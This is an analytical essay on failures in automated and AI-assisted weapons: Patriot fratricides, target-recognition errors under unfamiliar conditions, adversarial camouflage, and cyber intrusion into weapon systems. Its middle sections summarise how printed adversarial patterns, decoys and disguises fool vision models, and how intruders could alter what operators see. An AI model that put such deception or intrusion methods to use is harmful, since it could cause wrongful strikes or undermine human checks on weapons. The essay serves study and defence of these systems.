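A crew that aligns its radar and loads the right codes can still attack the wrong target if there is a mistake in the software or the rules it applies. Crews can correct a bad heading in the field, but they usually can't rewrite the program. Until the manufacturer sends a new version, they can only work around a programming fault, and only if they know about it. Every unit running the same version has the same fault.

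### How faults get into weapon software

The simplest faults are coding errors, where a programmer writes something other than what the design calls for. Scharre cites Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004), which gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower range would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA got the known errors in its space shuttle code down to zero, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and teams of engineers checking it. The rates are more than twenty years old and don't measure how many errors could affect a shot.

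A search for coding errors will miss a rule that is coded correctly but too broad. A rule for recognising a missile might look at an object's speed, height and angle of descent, and at whether it answers an IFF query. If the designers set wide limits, more types of missile will fit the rule, but so will more aircraft.

Other faults appear only when parts of a system interact, or when the system encounters a situation that nobody tested. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The designers obviously knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

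### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to protect the area never fired. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

The clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by one tenth. A computer that works in binary cannot store one tenth exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. Patriot's computer kept 24 binary digits and dropped the rest, which made its "one tenth" too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so the error had grown as follows:

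- 100 hours is 360,000 seconds, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds.
- A Scud travelling at 1,700 metres per second covers about 580 metres in that time.

The auditors' own figure was 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Either distance was enough to lose the target. After the radar first detected an object, the software predicted its next position and searched only a small region around that point. At Dhahran it searched the wrong place, found nothing and dropped the track.

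A partial repair made the old rounding error behind the slow clock dangerous, as Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). The prediction depends on the time between two radar readings. If both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, the error almost disappears when the software subtracts one from the other. But programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to only some parts of the program, so the software was comparing an accurate time with an inaccurate one, and the full error of a third of a second remained in the result.

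This was a missed target, not friendly fire. An operator with the power to approve or refuse each shot could not have helped, because the system never presented a target to fire at. Restarting the computer would have helped by resetting its clock to zero. Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks earlier. The Army then warned Patriot crews about "very long run times" but didn't say how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

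Even with a perfect clock, the battery might have failed to stop the Scud. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) cites a congressional investigation that credited Patriot with destroying at most four of 47 Scuds in the Gulf War. The number is disputed, and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long debate.

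### Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a crew. It has a human in the loop in semi-automatic mode but only a human on the loop in automatic mode.

The psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that one of the contractor's engineers told him the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army was prepared to accept a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are harder to tell apart, so when the Army first fielded it in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In 1991, Scud missiles left crews too little time to operate Patriot any other way. Hawley thinks that Patriot's apparent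 success against the Scuds made the Army trust the system too much.

By the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

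### A British Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As one began its descent, a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The radar had detected a real object coming towards the battery, but the software misidentified it. Its rule for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The inquiry thought the rule should have been much tighter and based on the missiles that Iraq was known to have. However, a tighter rule might miss a missile that Iraq had acquired in secret.

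IFF should have prevented the mistake, but it failed for two separate reasons. The aircraft's encrypted IFF probably had a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded that code into its equipment. The accident therefore involved a programming fault, a configuration error and a broken part.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them, queried it and got no reply, so they fired. They didn't need an order from above, because the rules of engagement allowed self-defence. Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence.

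According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may refer to different intervals. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting looks very dangerous to people who think a missile is coming at them.

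Unlike the F-15E crew over Serbia, the Patriot crew could not see their target, only a symbol that the faulty rule had produced. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the air traffic. The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, adds that the second Tornado's IFF was working. A crew that knew two aircraft were coming in to land together, one of them confirmed as friendly, would have had good reason to doubt the symbol.

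### An F-16 that fired first

The next day, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

Much less is public about the Patriot's side of this incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* says that the battery was preparing to fire, but does not say which rule the F-16 had triggered or whether its IFF had replied. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, says that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the controls to approve or stop a shot. The pilot had to decide based on a warning that a radar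 was tracking him, and there is no record of an order to attack that battery. His shot may have saved his life, but it was also friendly fire by a person.

### A Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

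On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala and killed him as he flew back to his aircraft carrier from a mission over central Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last email home.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference first caused the system to report a ballistic missile where there was none. An officer at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but he had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired. The missile, which used its own radar for the last part of the flight, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

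Central Command's summary gives a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told headquarters, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and judged that it was itself the target. Each report made the other units more confident, and headquarters ordered two missiles launched.

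The accounts differ on whether the headquarters meant to fire. If Central Command is right, people in the loop made a wrong decision after hearing several reports that agreed, whereas if Hawley is right, nobody decided to attack this target. The standby arrangement required a person to act before anything could fire, but in his account that action was an order to get ready, not the approval of a particular shot. Scharre gives the same account as Hawley but relied partly on him, so this is not independent confirmation.

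The accounts may be compatible on the sensor data. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals. This could have created false targets, which the software then matched with real aircraft nearby. The defence analyst John Pike said the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriots so close together. If Postol is right, two batteries could make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement would be weak confirmation. His explanation remains a hypothesis, and the full official reports are classified.

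Neither account mentions an IFF query. A lack of reply would not have warned the crew anyway, since a ballistic missile doesn't answer either. Operators could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at headquarters for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair because the board was judging the officer's decision in hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

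### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in the invasion, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18 percent) against friendly aircraft. This count excludes the F-16 incident, because the Patriot didn't fire.

The same two losses were rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Even such a rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

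With so few enemy missiles and so many flights, it is hard to keep friendly fire to an acceptable share of engagements. Nine enemy missiles were available to shoot at, so keeping that share below 1 percent would mean losing, on average, fewer than 0.1 friendly aircraft in the whole campaign. Over 41,000 flights, that allows about one mistake per 450,000 flights. Engineers could not demonstrate such a rate in a few dozen test flights.

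Eleven engagements are also too few to measure the error rate well. If they were a random sample, two errors in eleven would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. Patriots did engage all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The automatic design did the job the Army most wanted from it, but its faults appeared in the far more numerous encounters with aircraft that it was supposed to leave alone.

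### Hawley's findings on the crews

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who was responsible for Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley led the study that followed. Patriot's operators had once controlled engagements themselves, but automation had gradually turned them into supervisors. They spent most of their time watching a screen where nothing unusual happened, then had to understand a complicated situation in seconds. Hawley thinks people are very bad at this job and that good intentions don't change that.

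The Army had made it harder for crews to catch the Patriot's errors. After 1991 it shortened training, put less experienced people in the crews, and taught them to carry out drills by rote. The culture of the Patriot units favoured "trusting the system without question." Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this, so operators had little reason to look for mistakes.

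Hawley concludes that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. This claim is easiest to defend for a single shot. Suppose the software wrongly labels ten friendly aircraft as missiles. A crew that rejects eight of these labels reduces the wrong shots to two, but a crew that approves every label allows all ten, so the weapon is no more accurate than it would be by itself.

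The British inquiry described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained", but it also found that their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat, not on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Hawley's criticism is consistent with this, because he objects to the Army's training standard, and the crew had met it. He is not a neutral observer, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. But the Defense Science Board supported his main points. It also found that crews had learned to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control.

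The Army partly addressed this with a new setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It requires the operator's explicit consent before Patriot can engage a track. This removes the danger in the standby arrangement, because getting ready no longer means firing, but the operator still has to know when to refuse. In a 2006 operational test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team still saw friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003, and he blamed poor training for many of the difficulties.

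### Did the crews prevent further losses?

Scharre accepts that people failed to stop either shootdown, but he thinks the operators quickly regained control and kept individual mistakes from turning into mass fratricide. He thinks the circumstances of the F/A-18 shootdown were so unusual that they were unlikely to recur. But other friendly aircraft with faulty IFF might have matched the missile rule, and a Patriot that nobody could stop might have shot them down too.

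The record after each incident supports part of this:

| Incident | What people did next | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 23 | Units put launchers on standby | Ten days later, an order to make launchers ready led to the F/A-18 shootdown, in Hawley's account |
| F-16, March 24 | The pilot disabled the Patriot's radar | The encounter ended without casualties |
| F/A-18, April 2 | The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence | No further Patriot launches in the campaign |

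People responded to the errors, and after the last one they stopped all launches. But the decisive step came from the Air Force, not from an operator refusing a shot. Commanders could also have switched off a Patriot that selected its own targets, if they could still reach it. Scharre compares the real system with one that nobody could watch or halt, which makes the benefit of human control look as large as possible. The benefit may have been much smaller compared with an automatic Patriot under the same commanders.

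Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's public summary reports how often the software labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew refused to fire. That figure is needed to measure what the crews contributed. If there were fifty such refusals, requiring the crews' approval saved many lives, but if there were none, the crews made no difference until after the first mistake.

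According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, Patriot radars locked onto allied aircraft often enough to alarm the aircrews. Some pilots manoeuvred to escape and asked controllers in airborne radar planes to get the Patriot to break its lock. So most locks didn't end in a launch. This is weak, indirect evidence of how well the Patriot crews judged for themselves, because a radar can lock onto an aircraft without the software classing it as a missile, and in these cases the warning came from the pilot.

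Withdrawing permission to fire also made Patriot less able to stop ballistic missiles. Units now needed specific authorisation from the Air Force, and a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, the rule that protected friendly aircraft might have led to missed targets and deaths on the ground.

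The 2003 incidents are therefore good evidence that people can end a series of errors by taking a weapon out of use, but weak evidence that approving each shot does the same.

### The gun at Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun went out of control during an exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla and killed nine soldiers. Noah Shachtman's *Robot Cannon Kills 9, Wounds 14* (2007), in Wired, reports the early explanations. An army spokesman cited a mechanical problem. The gun, which had computerised controls, seemed to have jammed, and some sort of explosion followed before it began firing uncontrollably.

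Others suspected the software. The defence analyst Helmoed-Römer Heitman said that if a computer error was responsible, investigators might never find the cause. Richard Young, who ran a defence electronics company, doubted that the fault was purely mechanical and said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. This makes an earlier unresolved problem more plausible, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a faulty motor or sensor can also make a gun swing the wrong way. The military's own inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure. That is the best available explanation, but a published technical analysis would be a stronger basis for ruling out software.

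On either explanation, requiring approval of the target would not have protected the soldiers, because nobody had selected them as a target. They needed something that could cut the gun's power or physically stop its barrels from turning towards them. Young said that engineers at the earlier trials had tried to block the barrels with a steel pole on each side of the gun and a rope between the poles, but the gun knocked the poles down.

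## Learned target recognition: unfamiliar scenes and deliberate deception

Engineers could read the Patriot's rule for recognising missiles and see that its limits were too wide. Many newer weapons recognise targets with programs trained on labelled pictures, and nobody can read such a program's rule for "tank". Developers learn what the program does mainly by testing it, and they test only the conditions they think of.

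Both sides in Ukraine now use drones with AI. Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, describes a Ukrainian company that got rich selling pet cameras and now fits drones with image recognition. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cites The New York Times, these are the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from such a drone. The deaths alone don't show that the program mistook a civilian object for a military one, because it may have found exactly the kind of object its makers set it to find.

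### From a picture to a target

To build a recognition program, developers collect many pictures, and people draw a box around each object and name it. A computer then adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the program's boxes and names come close to the human ones. The trained program takes a new picture as a grid of brightness and colour values and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1, such as "tank, 0.83".

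The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. The weapon nominates this object as a target if the threshold is 0.7 but ignores it if the threshold is 0.9. Raising the threshold reduces unintended engagements but increases missed targets. No threshold eliminates both errors if some tractors score higher than some tanks.

Developers choose the threshold using pictures whose contents they already know. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) tested programs that find landmines lying on the ground. For each program they measured precision, the share of its detections that were real mines, and recall, the share of real mines that it detected. They then picked the threshold with the highest F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a weapon's owner may not want to, because a false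 alarm that would only delay a demining team could lead an army to destroy one of its own vehicles.

An output of "tank, 0.83" means an 83 percent chance that the object is a tank only if developers have checked that about 83 percent of objects with this score are tanks. Even then, it has that meaning only for pictures like the ones they checked.

### Why the score can stay high when the answer is wrong

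A program may learn to rely on something that happens to appear with the target in its training pictures. If every tank in those pictures stands on sand and every truck on a road, the program can learn to treat sand as evidence of a tank. This works well until the army moves somewhere else, where a truck parked on sand may get a high score as a tank.

Many programs also choose from a fixed list of labels and divide a total score of 1 among them. Suppose the list contains only tanks, cars and trucks, and the camera is pointed at a combine harvester. If the harvester looks much more like a tank than like a car or truck, "tank" may get 0.9. That score shows that "tank" fits better than the other labels, but it may still fit badly.

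*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes changes in what the inputs look like from changes in the labels. In one easily overlooked case, each kind of object looks the same but the proportions change. Suppose a program recognises 90 percent of tanks and mistakes 2 percent of tractors for tanks. Near the front, among 100 tanks and 100 tractors, it would nominate 90 tanks and 2 tractors as targets. In a farming district with 5 tanks and 1,000 tractors, it would nominate 4 or 5 tanks and 20 tractors. About four in five of its nominations there would be wrong, although its error rate for each kind of vehicle is the same in both places.

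### How much accuracy the programs lose

Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 versions of landmine-detection programs on pictures from Italy and tested them on American pictures with different backgrounds, slopes and camera distances. All 35 lost accuracy. The table shows roughly how three of them would perform on 100 mines, calculated from their precision and recall at the thresholds chosen for the Italian pictures.

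| Program | Location | Mines found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | Italy | 85 | 8 |
| YOLOv12-Small | United States | 40 | 47 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | Italy | 76 | 7 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | United States | 36 | 1 |
| RF-DETR-Large | Italy | 81 | 6 |
| RF-DETR-Large | United States | 68 | 9 |

ARI argues that learned programs remain confident when they are wrong in unfamiliar places, but gives no figures. YOLOv12-Small is an example, since all 47 of its false alarms scored above the threshold. D-FINE-XLarge instead scored most of the mines below its threshold, so it missed them but raised almost no false alarms. A weapon using YOLOv12-Small would have attacked many wrong objects, while one using D-FINE-XLarge would mostly have held its fire. The two had almost identical precision in Italy, so that measure did not predict this difference.

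Camouflaged military vehicles cause similar trouble. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a program on pictures of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage. On a 100-point scale for how well it found, named and outlined the vehicles, the program scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage but only 56.8 on real photographs of camouflaged ones. Branches and other foliage lowered the score to 54.1 and netting to 60.4. Multi-spectral camouflage, which changed the vehicles' surface but mostly left their outline visible, lowered it to 75.4.

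These were close-up pictures taken from the ground, and the vehicles were generally still easy to see. The difficulty was telling apart the different types, which included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2. An army that operates Leopards and fights T-90s would risk friendly fire if it confused the two. However, the developers had only 360 training pictures and tested one program, so a military with a large archive might do better.

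Weather can impair target recognition as much as camouflage does. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested a program that finds cars in aerial pictures. Its score fell from 56 to 34 out of 100 when they added artificial fog, rain, snow and changes in lighting. Radar images pose a similar problem because they change greatly with the sensor, the resolution and the viewing angle, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025).

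Image recognition has long been less reliable in unfamiliar scenes. Lekhak and colleagues cite earlier work by Baur and colleagues in which a landmine detector's accuracy fell from 99.3 percent to 71.5 percent on completely new pictures. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US military found that Maven's image recognition was of little use there because it had been trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan. ARI reports that the developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

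### Four ways to deceive a recognition program

An enemy can also deliberately change the conditions a recognition program faces, without hacking into the weapon. An adversarial input is an object or image altered to make the program misclassify it, such as a vehicle with a specially calculated pattern on its roof. Older methods of deception also work against these programs.

| Deception | Intended error | Would the same picture mislead a person? |
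|---|---|---|
| Camouflage, such as netting | Missing a vehicle or naming the wrong type | Often, especially at a distance |
| Decoy, such as an inflatable tank | Attacking something worthless | Often, unless heat or movement gives it away |
| Disguise, such as an armed boat made to look like a fishing boat | Treating a threat as harmless | Often |
| Adversarial pattern | Missing a vehicle or naming the wrong type | Probably seldom, because the vehicle is still visible under the pattern |

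The last column is a judgement based on the pictures, since the experiments described here tested programs, not human viewers. ARI also says that people can recognise adversarial inputs that algorithms cannot, but gives no measurements. The advantage may not last, because some designers try to deceive both people and programs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), a review, describes a vehicle camouflage meant to go unnoticed by both. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses patterns that blend a vehicle into its surroundings, so an odd-looking panel would no longer reveal it.

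Most research on adversarial patterns is about hiding a real target from the program. If the pattern works, the program doesn't nominate the target, so a person who only approves or refuses nominations can't correct the error, just as the crew at Dhahran had no Scud to approve. Someone has to watch the original pictures to catch it. An approver is more useful against decoys and false alarms, because the program has proposed an attack that the approver can refuse.

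### Printed patterns in the real world

To protect a real vehicle, a pattern that works in an edited picture must also work when it is printed and seen in sunlight from a distance. Woo and Lee report tests with printed sheets, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, on the roofs of real cars. Cameras filmed the cars from about 40 metres up on a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. Depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern, the program's average score fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal value.

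These figures describe changes in detection scores, not the share of cars that the program missed. If a car normally scores 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5, the program misses the car when its score is cut to 20 percent of normal (0.19) but still detects it at 75 percent (0.71). Woo and Lee credit the table of physical results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, who attacked a program from 2018, so the results may be a poor guide to current systems.

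Edited pictures were also a poor guide to which pattern would work best outdoors. Strips on the ground around the car reduced the score most in the edited pictures, but a sheet on the roof generally worked better in outdoor tests. Woo and Lee suggest this is because the roof sheet moves with the car and stays in view, while small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports less success with printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, photographed from nearly overhead at distances equivalent to about 21 to 49 metres for a full-size vehicle. The program detected the vehicle in all 21 pairs of pictures, with and without the decal. An attack that worked 13.3 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of failing 21 times in a row (0.867^21), so the experiment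 could not rule out the 12.1 percent success rate found in simulation.

Height and angle made a large difference in their simulations. Against one program that outlines vehicles, the decal succeeded 69 percent of the time from 19 to 30 metres but only 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres, with the camera pointing nearly straight down. It succeeded 29 percent of the time within 10 degrees of straight down and never beyond 60 degrees. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which simulated patterns covering much more of the vehicle, also found them more effective from higher angles. From lower angles, the tyres were visible, which helped the program recognise the vehicle.

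Much of the apparent effect may come from covering part of the vehicle with anything at all. In Shrestha and colleagues' tests of object detectors, an ordinary object of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of the measured success. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the program's score from 56 to 20, and the calculated pattern lowered it to 6. The random pattern therefore produced about 70 percent of the loss, which suggests that a tarpaulin might have much of the same effect.

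### Better programs against an enemy who chooses the conditions

The losses vary between learned programs. RF-DETR-Large found 68 of every 100 mines in the United States, while YOLOv12-Small found 40. More varied training data should help too, and militaries now have a great deal of it. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine to train AI for drones.

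Ramos notes that prominent defence leaders, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, expect more data and computing power to solve such problems, but he disagrees about ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a program can correctly label the child without determining which. Footage of many such scenes might help by showing which movements usually come before an attack. It would help less when an enemy deliberately behaves like a civilian, which can mislead people too.

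Larger models do not fully solve even the recognition problem. Lekhak and colleagues found that bigger versions of the same design were not consistently better in the new location. General-purpose AI systems can name far more kinds of object than a specialised detector, but they may still choose the wrong ones to attack. In a test by the American company Vals AI, leading systems marked civilians, medical staff and ambulances as strike targets, according to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026). The test covered 14 systems and used an AI-generated picture, so it is weak evidence of error rates in the field, but it does suggest that a system able to recognise an ambulance may still mark it as a target.

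An enemy can look for the conditions in which a recognition program does badly, and captured equipment makes this easier. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable, unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, simulated patterns on the hulls of uncrewed attack boats. The patterns hid the boats from a recognition program in up to 29 percent of attempts, but less often when the attacker knew less about the program. None of the 420 configurations he tested made the program label a hostile boat as harmless.

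Disguise is a more reliable way to deceive a target recognition system, and it requires no knowledge of the software. Houthi forces in Yemen have used fishing boats in attacks on ships, and some attack boats have carried dummies that made them look crewed. Such disguises could easily fool a human lookout with binoculars too.

### What defences achieve and cost

Stein and colleagues used image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to their training pictures. This raised the program's score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering a little under half of what it had lost, and did not lower its score on uncamouflaged vehicles. Even crude black bars across the pictures raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6, probably because the program learned to recognise partly hidden vehicles.

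The improvement was uneven. The version with the best overall score did slightly worse than the original on multi-spectral camouflage. Another version, with more training on realistic examples of each type, raised the multi-spectral score from 75.4 to 79.8 but scored only 64.9 overall. An enemy who knew which camouflage the developers had concentrated on could use a different type.

Robust programs can also be slow. On the same powerful processor, RF-DETR-Large handled 22 pictures a second and YOLOv12-Small about 400. The drone at Zaporizhzhia carried a small Nvidia computer, which Russia can obtain through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). Developers using a computer that small may have to give up some reliability in unfamiliar places to keep the program fast enough.

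Other defences look for the adversarial pattern and remove it from the picture. Woo and Lee cite work by Zheng and colleagues showing that a defence can locate patterns accurately without helping the detector much. A defence may also get too much credit if nobody tests it against an ordinary object of the same size, because it may only be undoing the effect of having something covered, whatever the pattern.

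Reifschneider proposes comparing the camera with a different sensor. If radar tracks a boat that the camera doesn't detect, the system raises an alarm, which defeats most attempts to hide. A disguised boat doesn't trigger this alarm, because the camera detects it but classifies it as harmless. To catch disguises, he checks whether the boat moves as a boat of its apparent type normally would, including how quickly it approaches the protected port or ship. In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by boats that looked recreational, this check caught 94 to 95 percent, while a simple speed limit caught 12 percent.

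An attacker can stay below both limits by approaching slowly, but then needs about half an hour to cover six nautical miles. An attacker that seems to be passing by and turns late may leave only about a minute's warning. Together, the two checks also flagged 4.9 percent of harmless boats and 12.3 percent of recreational ones. If 200 recreational boats came near a port in a day, about 25 would set off false alarms. That many false alarms may be tolerable for a system that sends a patrol boat or asks a person to look, but not for one that opens fire.

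### Why a second look can help

People and learned programs often make different mistakes because they use different evidence. A pattern on a truck's roof can push the program's score below the threshold, while a person still sees a truck. Anyone who has been on a farm would recognise the harvester that the program scores 0.9 as a tank. But the program doesn't get tired or expect an attack, and one trained on enough pictures of farm tools might have recognised the sickles in Kunar.

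The approver has to see the picture, though. An approver who sees only "tank, 0.9" is no better placed to recognise the harvester than the Patriot crew was to recognise the Tornado. Even with the picture, some deceptions fool both the person and the program. If netting hides the shape of a distant vehicle, a person looking through the same camera may be no better than the program at identifying it, and may need a heat image or a view from another angle.

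## Hacking, hijacked links and false navigation signals

Camouflage and printed patterns change the image a weapon's camera captures. An enemy may also interfere with the weapon's software, radio link or navigation, and some of these attacks can mislead both the weapon and the person who approves its shots.

### Five routes of attack

An enemy can take at least five routes:

| Route | What the attacker gains | Would a person approving shots notice? |
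|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the software | Control of the weapon's data, its display or the weapon itself | Only with information that the intruder hasn't altered |
| Tampering in the supply chain | A hidden fault, in place before delivery | Probably not until the fault takes effect |
| Seizing the control link | The ability to send commands as if from the operator | Often, because the weapon stops obeying, but perhaps too late |
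| Spoofing navigation | A weapon that is in the wrong place or heading for it | Yes, if a live picture shows the wrong scenery |
| Exploiting predictable behaviour | A weapon that does what the enemy wants while working normally | Sometimes, if the person recognises the trick |

An adversary can exploit a system's predictable behaviour without breaking into it. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking" and gives an example from the stock market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Five years later, US prosecutors charged a London trader with using trading algorithms to manipulate the market, and a regulator said he had helped to create the conditions for the crash. Researchers still dispute how much he contributed. In war, an enemy who knows that a gun fires at anything small and fast could send cheap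 decoys until the gun runs out of ammunition.

Scharre argues that people are harder to hack than machines. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces would probably suspect a trick, and might reject target coordinates that matched his own base. But near Kandahar in 2001, a bomber crew received the coordinates of the people who had requested the strike, and bombed them. People can't recognize a location from its coordinates until someone plots them on a map. A competent enemy would also send an order that looked routine rather than an absurd one.

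The operator's approval may not be secure either. If the button only sends a message to the software, an intruder who controls the software may be able to send the same message. A switch that physically connects the firing circuit is harder to bypass, but an intruder who can alter what the screen shows may still trick the operator into pressing it.

### What testers reached between 2012 and 2017

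The US military has teams that attack its own systems to find weaknesses. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, reviewed their results and found that nearly all the major weapon systems tested during development between 2012 and 2017 had vulnerabilities that could stop them from carrying out their missions.

Two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems included commercial or open-source software with default passwords that nobody had changed, so the testers looked them up on the internet. A Pentagon test official cautioned that these times are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months or years trying to break in.

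The most worrying result for the practical case is that one team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens live and manipulate the system. Another team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. An intruder who can do that might also be able to add a false missile to the screen or remove a real one. The operator would then be in much the same position as the Patriot crew that saw a Tornado labelled as a missile.

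Operators often failed to notice the intruders. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately making "noise". When testers rebooted one system, its operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it.

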